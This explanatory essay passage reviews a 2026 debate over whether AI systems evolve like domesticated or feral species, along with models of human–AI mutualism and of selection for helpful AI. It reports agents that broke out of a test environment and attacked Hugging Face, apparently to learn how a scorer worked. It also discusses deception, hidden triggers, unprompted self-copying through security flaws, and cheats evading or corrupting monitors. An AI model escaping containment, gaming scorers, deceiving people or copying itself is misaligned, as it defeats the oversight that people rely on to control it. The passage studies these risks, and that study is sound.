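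Boudry accepts that harm could follow but attributes it to the people who choose the systems. Tobacco companies made cigarettes as appealing and addictive as they could, and we can explain that without supposing that tobacco has selfish genes. He has a point about the word "selfish", but his paper with Friederich treats unreflective copying as fairly blind, and much selection for attention is unreflective. A platform's software can promote whichever chatbot people use longest without any manager wanting users to become dependent on it.

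The disagreement is also partly about what "domesticated" means. A chatbot that exploits lonely users for a subscription fee would be domesticated in Boudry's sense, even though its users would be worse off.

### Breeding for intelligence

Developers select AI systems for intelligence, whereas people have bred animals for their fur, milk or size, none of which helps an animal escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that selecting for intelligence makes AI systems better able to deceive people and escape control. People control cattle largely because they are cleverer than cattle, and selecting for intelligence reduces that kind of advantage over AI systems.

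Boudry replies that more intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak test because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it. They expect developers to build systems that do understand their own situation, because such systems would be more powerful. Better knowledge of computer security could give a program a new way to evade its operators, but playing better chess does not.

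Boudry is still right that ability and inclination are different. A system that could escape but has no tendency to try will stay where it is. But as ability grows, safety comes to depend on inclination alone. A farmer who breeds an unusually restless bull can still contain it with a fence. If nothing can contain a very capable AI system, its breeders have to get its inclinations right in every generation.

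Such inclinations might also arise without evolution. According to the instrumental convergence argument, staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may try to avoid shutdown even if nobody selected it for that. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as outside their paper's scope, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. If it is correct, domestication would have to overcome a tendency that grows as systems become more intelligent.

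In July 2026, Müller and colleagues added that there is a trade-off between how useful an AI system is and how easily people can control it. Boudry's later answer does not discuss this trade-off, and neither side has measured how much usefulness is lost when a system is made easier to control.

### Judging AI systems by their behaviour

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue in their July answer that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough. Such testing can miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something disastrous once per 100,000 tasks. The chance that it passes 30,000 tests without doing so is 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If users then gave it 10 million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 disasters a day.

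In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but says that breeders worked the same way for millennia, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. His earlier paper with Friederich acknowledges that selecting this way can go wrong, as it did when breeding reactivated a dormant gene and made potatoes poisonous.

The history of breeding shows that people can get useful results without understanding how it works. It is less informative about rare failures in AI systems, because people can copy an AI system to millions of machines at once, while a new potato variety spreads only as fast as farmers can grow it. A potato also cannot recognise that it is being tested, whereas Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting it would try to subvert the process.

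The sides disagree about whether AI systems already deceive people. The April paper claimed that models show skill at deception and that hidden triggers, which set off unwanted behaviour when a particular input appears, can survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry replied that language models imitate text written by people, so a model will say what a rogue AI would say in a story about one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, deception serves the deceiver's reproduction. A moth's wing markings deceive predators because moths with those markings leave more offspring, even though no moth understands this.

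In July, the authors answered that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training, and could help the system gain further abilities, including replication. This answer is strong where harm is the concern, because blackmail harms its victim just as much if the blackmailer was imitating a novel. Boudry partly concedes this, saying that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

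Boudry also claims that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on whether it spreads. This is doubtful, and it seems to conflict with his own observation that AI companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If companies do that, deception affects which models spread. But companies can only act on the deception they detect, so a model that conceals its faults well may be released and copied when a clumsier one is not. Nobody has shown that this process has made models more deceptive over many generations, but Boudry's answer does not rule it out.

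### A race towards better alignment

Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's claim that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, meaning that they compete to make models that behave as people intend. According to Boudry, Rinehart points out that newer models score better on alignment tests, and argues that companies under pressure to release models have strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Boudry calls this domestication "working as advertised".

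The argument is plausible, since few businesses want an assistant that ignores instructions. But the rise in scores may not be due to competition. Public pressure or the developers' own concern about safety could have caused it instead. The tests also measure behaviour, so they share the weakness of all phenotypic testing: a system can score well without having the trait the test is meant to detect, as Sims's creatures did.

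Harm can also increase as scores improve if people give AI systems more to do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and its successor in 2. If customers give the old model 1 million tasks and the new one 10 million, incidents rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

Developers' disclosures in 2026 suggest this worry is realistic. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. One reader told Boudry that the incident showed the boundary between domesticated and feral AI collapsing.

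That reading goes too far, because the agents were not a breeding population competing to survive, and OpenAI still decided which models to train next. But the incident is evidence against treating better test scores as proof of control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also cite Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills as evidence that capabilities are improving at an alarming rate. If competition improves both alignment and capability, the important question is which improves faster, and Rinehart's observation does not settle it.

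### If suppression fails

The two sides agree that feral AI systems would be hard to eliminate. Deleting them could leave the copies that are best at hiding to multiply, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones. Suppose there are a million feral copies, and 100 of them can hide from detection. Each week, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, and the survivors then double. After three weeks, only about 590 copies remain, but almost all of them can hide. The hidden copies grow by 80% a week, so there are over a million again by the sixteenth week.

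According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the authors therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry expects a less dramatic outcome. The calculation assumes that defenders never improve, but real ones do. For decades, antivirus firms have fought computer viruses, including some that alter their own code, without a true catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

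Another reader of his blog thought that feral AI systems might stay fairly gentle. Feral dogs are more aggressive than pets, but they still behave more like dogs than wolves because their ancestors were domesticated. How long this gentleness would last depends on how quickly AI generations pass, as with inherited kindness.

Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that kills off its hosts usually dies with them, so the comparison is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people. A system that needed electricity and computers but not people would be more like a competitor. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. The Brighter Side of News explains that the cyanobacteria did this without intending to dominate.

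Boudry mentions the counterexample that humans drove several large animal species to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would face competition from domesticated AI. He may be right, but people's safety would then depend on the domesticated systems being both stronger than the feral ones and reliably on people's side.

### How close the danger is

Boudry developed these replies in his essay and condensed them into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). The letter and the reply from Müller and colleagues differ mainly on timing. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that self-improvement experiments remained in closed environments. By July, Müller and colleagues cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, and of unauthorised copying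 through security flaws. They said this was not yet a consequence of evolution but would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

*What Does AI Want?*, Boudry's response, does not address those reports, which are probably the most important unanswered point against him. He argues that AI systems have only narrow, programmed goals and will sit idle until someone asks them for something. But a system can evolve without a deep desire to survive, as Tierra's programs did. The authors' July answer also does not address Boudry's point about many breeders, and copying in an experiment is far from sustaining a population that can pay for its own computers and persist for many generations.

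The authors think uncertainty is a reason to act now. They cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left children blind, and some governments suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophic, irreversible risks.

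This disagreement matters less for a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which both sides support. The ban would probably do little harm, because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Enforcing it would require a way to tell when a system is close to evolving by itself. Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties: autonomous copying, lasting inheritance of things such as prompts and memories, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to outside resources.

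## What keeps partners from different species cooperating

Domestication requires people to control how AI systems reproduce, but mutualism does not. Bees and flowering plants have helped each other for over 100 million years, although neither breeds the other. Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly rests on this kind of relationship. Both sides have to gain, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures the gain against what each side would have without the other.

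Cooperation between species needs explaining because, as Darwin recognised, natural selection cannot favour a trait in one species solely for the good of another. In *The evolution of cooperation* (2004), the biologist Joel Sachs and colleagues sorted the possible explanations into shared genes, by-product benefits and directed reciprocation, which means cooperating with individuals who give in return. People and AI systems share no genes, so Hamilton's rule, which explains cooperation between relatives, does not apply to them. Biologists divide directed reciprocation into partner-fidelity feedback and partner choice. Together with by-product benefits, that leaves three mechanisms that might apply to AI.

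### By-product benefits

A by-product benefit is help that an organism gives others by doing what is best for itself. Cattle drop dung whether or not anything eats it. Dung beetles eat it and bury it for their young, which clears the pasture and leaves flies with fewer places to breed. Neither a cow nor a beetle would gain an advantage by cheating, that is, by withholding its help.

By-product benefits last only as long as the behaviour that produces them. Suppose a coding agent keeps its working notes in plain English because its training made it best at English. Its operators can read the notes and catch mistakes without any extra work by the agent. If a later version works faster in a compressed notation that nobody can read, developers who compete on speed will have a reason to adopt it, and the benefit will disappear.

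### Partner-fidelity feedback

Helping a partner can benefit the helper, even when it uses up the helper's own resources, if the two stay together long enough for each to gain from the other's success. Aphids carry bacteria that make nutrients missing from plant sap, and they pass these bacteria on to their offspring. Bacteria that starve their aphid therefore lose their own route into the next generation. Biologists call this partner-fidelity feedback, and it works even if neither partner can recognise when the other is cheating.

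The feedback weakens when many helpers share one partner. Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, small lumps on the roots of legumes such as peas and soybeans. They fix nitrogen, turning it from a gas in the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return. Suppose that fixing nitrogen reduces a strain's growth by 10%, and that a plant whose bacteria all fix nitrogen can support 30% more bacterial growth than one whose bacteria fix none. A strain that has a plant to itself grows 17% more if it fixes nitrogen (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). But if ten equally common strains share the plant and only one fixes nitrogen, the benefit to each is only 3%. The strain that fixes nitrogen then grows about 7% less than if none did (0.9 × 1.03 ≈ 0.93), while the other nine grow 3% more.

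Rhizobia are usually in the second situation. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) explains that several strains usually infect a plant, and that each new plant gets its bacteria from the soil, not from its parent. The models in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues, 2002) also count against the idea that rhizobia fix nitrogen because a bigger plant can give them more.

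An AI system that serves a single firm resembles the aphid's bacteria. If a hospital chain trains its own model and the model's good advice attracts patients, the chain can afford to run more copies. A model that thousands of competing firms use is more like a rhizobium. Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole. If one AI lineage makes people better able to support AI, its rivals may share the gain without contributing. Loyalty to one firm also does not protect outsiders. For example, the hospital chain's model might spread faster if it overcharged insurers.

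### Partner choice and sanctions

Partner choice means favouring partners that help more, and sanctions mean withdrawing support from those that help less. The boundary between these mechanisms and partner-fidelity feedback is disputed, since a plant may starve a bad partner simply because the partner has weakened it. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* proposes that partner choice requires that cooperators can direct their help to other cooperators.

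Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, tested whether soybeans impose sanctions on bacteria that fail to fix nitrogen. A bad strain might reproduce poorly for reasons unrelated to sanctions, so they used a single strain that normally fixes nitrogen instead of comparing good strains with bad ones. They replaced the air around some of the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria there almost no nitrogen to fix and so turned them into cheats without any genetic change. According to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*, nitrogen fixation fell to 1% of normal.

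The researchers compared 11 pairs of whole plants, then 12 plants whose roots they had split between the two atmospheres, and finally individual nodules. Forced cheating reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about 50%. The split-root comparison is the most informative because it shows that a plant can penalise one part of its root system while supporting another. The plants seemed to supply less oxygen to the idle nodules, which may be how they impose the penalty.

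Whether such a penalty deters cheating depends on how much faster a strain could grow by cheating. If cheating would otherwise let it grow 30% faster, a 50% penalty leaves it with 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 of a cooperator's growth. Cheating would have to more than double growth to give a strain an advantage. But if plants caught just one cheat in five, the average penalty would be 10%, and cheating would be an advantage once it raised growth by more than about 11%.

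Later experiments with peas suggest that plants sanction bacteria more strongly when they have an alternative partner. *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024) found that when each plant received only one strain, nodules with nitrogen-fixing bacteria were 21% larger than nodules with non-fixing bacteria. When plants received both strains, the fixing nodules were 35% larger than in single-strain plants and the non-fixing nodules were 20% smaller, which made the fixing nodules about twice the size of the non-fixing ones.

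A poor strain might still escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells. *Managing Friends and Foes* did find some sanctions within shared nodules, but these weakened when aphids attacked the plant.

Customers practise partner choice when they switch from one AI supplier to another. Like pea plants, they can discriminate better when they have a real alternative. They also reward whole products, so a model that secretly collects private data can succeed inside an otherwise excellent app. A firm in a financial crisis may check its AI systems less carefully, much as a pea plant under attack discriminates less within its nodules.

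Mohseni calculates how strong sanctions on AI systems would have to be. He assumes that variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Well-behaved variants leave a share *x* of those resources to people, and cheats leave nothing. Monitors catch a cheat with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Cheats then spread if

σ × q < x.

If well-behaved variants leave 10% of their resources to people and monitors take half of a detected cheat's resources, monitors must catch more than one cheat in five to stop cheats from spreading. This is harder if the monitors come from the same AI population, because cheats then spread among the monitors too. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of cheats if no monitor cheated. Cheats then die out if they start below 75% of the population and take over if they start above it. If well-behaved variants leave people 30%, this tipping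 point falls to 25%, so more generous AI systems need stronger protection from their rivals.

### How mutualisms end

Mutualisms depend on conditions, so the same two species can help each other in one place and not in another. The ecologist Judith Bronstein emphasised this in a 1994 paper on what she called conditional outcomes.

A mutualism can fail when one partner cheats and the other cannot stop it, but cheating does not always destroy the relationship. Rhizobia that fix little nitrogen are common in some places, according to *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, yet legumes still form nodules. A mutualism between people and AI could likewise survive a good deal of fraud and bad service, though people would benefit less from it.

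Cooperation can also end because a partner becomes self-sufficient. Sanctions can't prevent this, since they work by withholding something the partner needs. Mohseni's example is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism whose ancestors had mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells. It lost them after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. He also gives the economic example of horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

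He turns this into a condition for AI. Suppose that an AI population that does not care about people would produce 80% as much without them. It gains at most 20% of its output from their cooperation, so it will give up at most 20% of the available resources to keep them cooperating. If people need 30% to be as well off as they were before AI, no voluntary exchange can leave both sides better off. If AI made people's resources so productive that they needed only 10%, exchange might work again. If the AI population could produce just as much without people, exchange could not work however little they needed.

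A mutualism can end without harming anyone. Mohseni accepts that an AI population might leave people as they were if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. He expects competition for land, energy and materials to prevent this, but his expectation depends on AI systems having goals that more resources would always help them achieve.

### Mitochondria and lost autonomy

A third possibility is that both partners still need each other but only one keeps any control. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but most of their genes have since moved to the nucleus of the host cell. This could happen one gene at a time. A copy of a gene reached the nucleus by accident, and the cell began to make the protein from that copy and deliver it to the mitochondrion. A mutation could then delete the original gene without doing harm, which left the mitochondrion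 unable to make the protein itself. Human mitochondria now have only 37 genes, 13 of them for proteins, and rely on genes in the nucleus for about a thousand other proteins.

The partnership between cells and their mitochondria has lasted for more than a billion years because the cell needs energy and its mitochondria cannot live anywhere else. Partner-fidelity feedback also holds the two together, since human mitochondria pass from mother to child and gain little from harming her. The partnership does not require mitochondria to control when they divide or what they make.

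AI systems are now closer to the mitochondrion's position, because developers hold their weights and decide when to copy them. But people could end up in that position instead. They might hand over farms, power grids and factories one task at a time and lose the skills to take them back, while AI systems still needed something only people could supply. Both populations might then last for a very long time, with people having almost no say in their own lives. Mohseni sees the same risk in comparisons with domestication, since people would be the domesticated partner.

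### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers can design what an AI system inherits. A soybean can only starve a bad partner, whereas a developer can retrain one, so people have a stronger tool than any plant does. But design can also make AI systems self-sufficient much sooner than evolution would. Customers want systems that recover from faults without waiting for a technician, so firms have a reason to build the independence that would weaken people's position.

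AI generations are also short, though that alone may not determine whether cooperation lasts. Rhizobia reproduce far faster than legumes such as soybeans, yet the two have lived together for tens of millions of years. One reason may be that the plant responds when it gets too little nitrogen, and a bacterium cannot easily fake supplying it. People often judge AI systems by test scores or pleasant answers, which are easier to fake. They also adapt their rules slowly. If a new model appears every six months and a law takes two years to pass, four new models will appear after the law is drafted and before it passes.

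Copying between lineages weakens the link between helping and being rewarded. If a developer spends heavily to make its model honest and a competitor cheaply distils that model, honest behaviour spreads, which is good for users. But the first developer gains less from its spending, so other developers may not make the same investment. A trick for evading monitors can spread in the same way. Bacteria also exchange genes, but they cannot inspect a rival and choose which of its abilities to copy, as developers can.

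### Chakraborty's model of human-AI mutualism

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, offers a mathematical model of mutualism between people and AI systems. He thinks that similar conditions stabilise mutualism between species and between people and AI, though he does not treat AI as literally another species. Lo and Zhao describe his work as a study of coupled populations, but the numbers of people and AI systems in the model stay fixed. The model tracks changes in the physical viability, trust and social legitimacy of each person and AI system, and in each AI system's level of development.

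The model scores how well a person and an AI system suit each other:

m = ½ × (match between the person's needs and what the AI supplies + match between the AI's needs and what the person supplies).

Each match runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying *m* by the amount of contact between the two gives the strength of their mutual benefit. If *x* is the list of all the levels, it changes over time according to

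dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³, where A = Q + γG + λK − δM.

Here *b* is outside support, and the term νx³ stops runaway growth. *Q* represents self-limitation, *G* governance, *K* penalties for conflict and *M* mutual benefit. The letters γ, λ and δ are weights. Chakraborty proves that the system settles at the same point from any start if

smallest eigenvalue of (Q + γG + λK) > δ × largest eigenvalue of M.

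In other words, the restraints at their weakest have to exceed mutual reinforcement at its strongest.

In a version with one person and one AI system, each level rises by 1 unit per period from outside support, falls by *c* times itself because of restraints, and rises by *k* times the other's level through mutual benefit. Without the cubic term, both levels settle at 1/(c − k) if *c* is greater than *k*. If *c* is 2 and *k* is 1, both settle at 1. Raising *k* to 1.5 doubles both levels but brings the system closer to instability. Raising *c* to 3 while *k* stays at 1 makes the system more stable but halves both levels. Mutual benefit therefore helps both sides but also makes the system less stable, and governance can be too strong as well as too weak.

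Chakraborty finds the same pattern in simulations. His coexistence index, which is high when people, AI systems and governance all do well and conflict is low, reached 0.991 with moderate governance but fell to 0.320 with none and 0.352 with too much. He also tried 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state with little benefit. Domination mainly resulted from a high starting level of AI development. These percentages depend on the starting points he chose, so they are not probabilities. Because the simulations reached more than one outcome, they do not meet the stability condition, which allows only one.

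Chakraborty acknowledges that the variables are abstract, that the simulations measure nothing in the real world, and that the model omits hidden information and deliberate misrepresentation. The scoring formula also cannot represent one-sided dependence, because the model applies the same score, *m*, in both directions. If an AI system meets all of a person's needs and the person supplies nothing the AI needs, *m* is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as for a pair who each meet half of the other's needs. The model fixes needs and supplies, so no AI system in it can become self-sufficient.

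The equations also move the system towards a higher overall coexistence score at every moment. Under them, no AI system can gain by lowering that score, and no lineage can replace another by cheating. Lo and Zhao's own model includes competing lineages, so they can ask whether the behaviour that sustains a mutualism would survive selection.

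## A model of when selection favours AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao, financial economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model competition between helpful and self-serving AI lineages in a preprint of November 2026. They start from Butler's conjecture about dependence and kindness, and find that dependence is not enough. Selection favours helpfulness only if people give more support to the AI systems that have helped them, and even then it may favour too little helpfulness for people to survive.

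### The set-up

The individuals in the model are AI instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model, so a larger system counts as several instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more copies. A helpful instance, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned", spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. Each lineage has an inherited policy, the share of its instances that help.

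Most generations are normal, but each has probability *p* of a shock, a failure that hits all instances at once, such as a fault in shared weights or a collapse in the power supply. After a shock, an instance has successors only if the lineage or people restore it. The lineage can restore some instances by itself, which provides *hA* successors per instance. People provide *hH* extra successors for each instance they choose to help.

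People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If they choose at random, *s* is 1/2, and if they restore every helpful instance and no self-directed ones, *s* is 1. The advantage of being helpful is the difference between the two probabilities, *r* = 2*s* − 1. For example, if *s* is 0.95, people restore 95% of helpful instances and 5% of self-directed ones, so *r* is 0.90. This is a form of partner choice in which people do the choosing.

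If *m* is the number of successors a self-directed instance can pay for in a normal generation, the average numbers of successors are as follows.

| Instance | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | m(1 − c) | s × hH + hA |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − s) × hH + hA |

Helping therefore reduces reproduction in normal times and increases it after a shock.

### Helping as insurance

A lineage's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by the growth factor of each generation, so one terrible generation can cancel many good ones. A lineage that doubles for nine generations and loses every copy in the tenth is extinct, despite its high average growth factor.

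Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a simple example of how this affects selection. Suppose the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another action in the other 20%, and copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. If all copies in a lineage always take the first action, they succeed 80% of the time. If a lineage splits its copies 80/20 between the actions, the average copy succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the split lineage grows faster in the long run, because the other dies out as soon as the environment rewards the second action. The paper notes that the exact split depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on the wrong action leaving no successors.

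Helping people can work the same way. Suppose *p* is 0.02, so a shock comes once every 50 generations on average, and helping costs a tenth of an instance's earnings. Suppose also that people target perfectly and no lineage can restore itself. The table follows five lineages through 49 normal generations and one shock. It sets *m* and *hH* to 1 because they multiply every lineage's size by the same amount.

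| Helpful share | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shock | Size after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.074 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The lineage with 20% helpful instances ends up largest. The purely self-directed lineage does best until the shock wipes it out. The fully helpful lineage gets through the shock intact, but its protection slows its growth so much in the other 49 generations that it ends up less than a tenth the size of the 20% lineage.

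The insurance works only if helpful instances get more restoration than others. If people restore all lineages alike, a lineage that makes people better at restoring AI systems helps its rivals as much as itself. It still falls behind those rivals in every normal generation, so it can lose even if it does people enormous good. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours no helpfulness at all when people choose at random which lineages to restore.

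### How much helpfulness selection favours

Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. If *f* is the helpful share, that average is

p × log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f × r × hH] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)].

In the simplest case, with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a small increase in *f* adds *p*/*f* to the first term and takes (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*) from the second. The two are equal when *f* = *p*/*c*, which gives the 20% in the table. In general, as long as people target better than chance, selection favours

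helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which is high when shocks are common and helping people takes few resources. The second accounts for people's mistakes, which give some protection to self-directed instances that don't help people. The third accounts for the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

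With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, the share is 20% if targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself. If targeting accuracy falls to 0.95, the second term is 0.98 × 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.05, and the share drops to about 15%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can (*hA*/*hH* = 0.10), the third term subtracts another 0.11, leaving about 4%.

The share soon reaches zero. Under perfect targeting, helpfulness disappears once the lineage can restore itself about 20% as well as people can, and at an accuracy of 0.95 the limit is about 13%. If people's accuracy is no higher than about 0.86, helpfulness does not evolve even in a lineage that cannot restore itself at all. Selection would therefore stop favouring helpfulness once AI systems became somewhat less dependent on people, even if they were not yet independent.

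The formula also implies that if engineers halve the frequency of shocks by making AI infrastructure more reliable, the most that restoration can support falls from 20% to 10%. Fewer failures are good in themselves, but they make insurance against failure less valuable.

These figures assume that a lineage's instances fail together but act independently, so that some can help while others do not. Copies with identical weights may well act alike, especially if they are parts of one system. Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case, in which all of a lineage's instances take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full helpfulness or none, and the conditions for helpfulness are much harder to meet than when instances act independently. In the running example, full helpfulness wins under perfect targeting only if the lineage can restore itself less than about 0.6% as well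 as people can. If it cannot restore itself at all, people's accuracy must exceed about 0.994.

The result also depends on the length of a generation. If developers release models twice as often, each generation has about half the chance of a shock. The best-case share then halves if helping still costs a tenth of each generation's earnings. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that this dependence is partly a matter of definition, so the 20% should not be taken to describe any real product line.

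### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward helpful instances when nothing has gone wrong, for example with money, data or hardware. Let *B* be the reward, as a fraction of what an instance normally earns. Selection favours full helpfulness if *r* × *B* is at least *c*. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with *r* in the place of relatedness. At an accuracy of 0.95 and a cost of 0.10, a reward of about 11% is enough. If accuracy falls to 0.75, people have to offer 20%, because a quarter of the self-directed instances collect the reward too.

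Smaller rewards also raise the favoured share. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.95, a reward of 5% roughly doubles it, from 15% to 31%. Restoration after rare disasters is a weak incentive by comparison.

Most of Lo and Zhao's later results leave rewards out, which makes them pessimistic in one respect. AI developers depend on payments made in normal times, and customers pay more for systems that serve them well. But customers may also pay for systems that harm other people, whereas *B* in the model is a reward for service that benefits people in general. How closely payment follows public benefit is an empirical question outside the model.

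### Three ways to lose helpfulness

Helpfulness needs lineages that depend on human restoration and people who target it well. Selection can undermine both.

A lineage can spend its resources on repairing itself instead of on helping people. Suppose *hH* is 1, *c* is 0.10 and people's accuracy is 0.95. A lineage that spends 1% of its earnings on helping gets 0.09 more successors per instance after a shock. If spending the same 1% on backup systems would add 0.08 successors per instance, selection favours helping. If better technology raises the gain from backup systems to 0.10, selection favours them instead, and the helpful share falls straight to zero.

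Helpfulness declines gradually when a lineage gains the ability to restore itself without spending any of its earnings. If self-repair does use earnings, helpfulness drops suddenly, because the lineage puts all its spending on protection into either helping or self-repair, whichever protects it more for the same amount. Just after the switch to self-repair, the lineage in this example still spends about 1.5% of its earnings on protection, assuming shocks in 2% of generations, but none of that goes to helping people. Lo and Zhao checked the result by simulating more than 10,000 types of lineage over 100,000 generations. Someone tracking only helpfulness would get little warning, because the drop depends on how much a lineage must spend on self-repair.

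Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore a million instances after a shock, lineages can restore 2% of their instances by themselves, and accuracy is 0.95. With a million instances in existence, the favoured share is about 12%. With five million, each instance can expect only a fifth as much human help, and the share is about 4%. Above roughly 6.7 million, the share is zero.

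Whether this loss is permanent depends on how fast the AI population grows without people. In the example, if self-directed instances increase by more than about 8% in a normal generation, their growth outweighs their losses in shocks, so the population grows without limit and helpfulness disappears for good. If they grow more slowly, shocks keep cutting the population back, and helpfulness can return for a time. The argument applies best to scarce human labour, such as replacing damaged hardware. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and Lo and Zhao treat restoration as similarly unlimited later in the model.

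The third danger is that people are tempted to leave targeting to others. Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and the benefits may go to everybody, which would make targeting a public good. Suppose that each of 1,000 buyers can spend £10 on careful checking, and that each buyer's checking produces £50 of benefits, spread equally over all 1,000. If everyone checks, everyone is £40 better off. But any one buyer who stops checking saves £10 and loses only 5p in benefits.

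In the model, some people target carefully and others choose at random, and they pass these habits to their descendants. If the benefits of helpful AI reach everyone equally, careful people have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can last, but only once enough people do it. In the running example, if careful people have an accuracy of 0.95, they must make up about 79% of the population before selection favours any helpfulness in AI. Below that share, careful people spend effort on targeting but get no benefit from it.

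This part of the model is the least convincing as a prediction. People do not usually inherit their shopping habits genetically, and they can change them within a week. They can also pay inspectors through taxes, so that each buyer doesn't have to check. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions and collective decisions could change the result. But people are still tempted to free-ride, and free-riding can spread much faster by imitation than by genetic inheritance.

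Mohseni finds a similar problem among AI systems. If several systems all care somewhat about people, each benefits when another gives people resources. In his model, systems that keep more resources spread faster, so if even one system with resources cares too little about people, people's share falls until they are no better off than before AI, and possibly worse off.

### How much helpfulness people need

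The favoured share says nothing about whether people survive, so Lo and Zhao add a separate equation for the human population:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm).

Exposure is how much AI activity affects people, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person. Benefit is the effect of helpful activity on human growth, and harm is the effect of self-directed activity on human growth.

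If exposure can rise without limit, the AI term eventually outweighs everything else, and people survive only if the part in brackets is not negative. The helpful share must then be at least harm/(benefit + harm), which is one half when benefit and harm are equal and two thirds when harm is twice the benefit. A ceiling on exposure lowers the requirement, because people's ordinary growth can make up for some harm. For instance, if growth without AI is 0.2 per human generation, benefit and harm are both 0.5, and exposure cannot exceed 1, the helpful share must be at least 30%.

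In the running example, the share reached 20% at most. With helping at a cost of 10%, raising it to half through restoration alone would require shocks in at least 5% of generations, even with perfect targeting. Adding a reward of about 7% of normal earnings would raise the share to half at an accuracy of 0.95 and the original shock rate of 2%.

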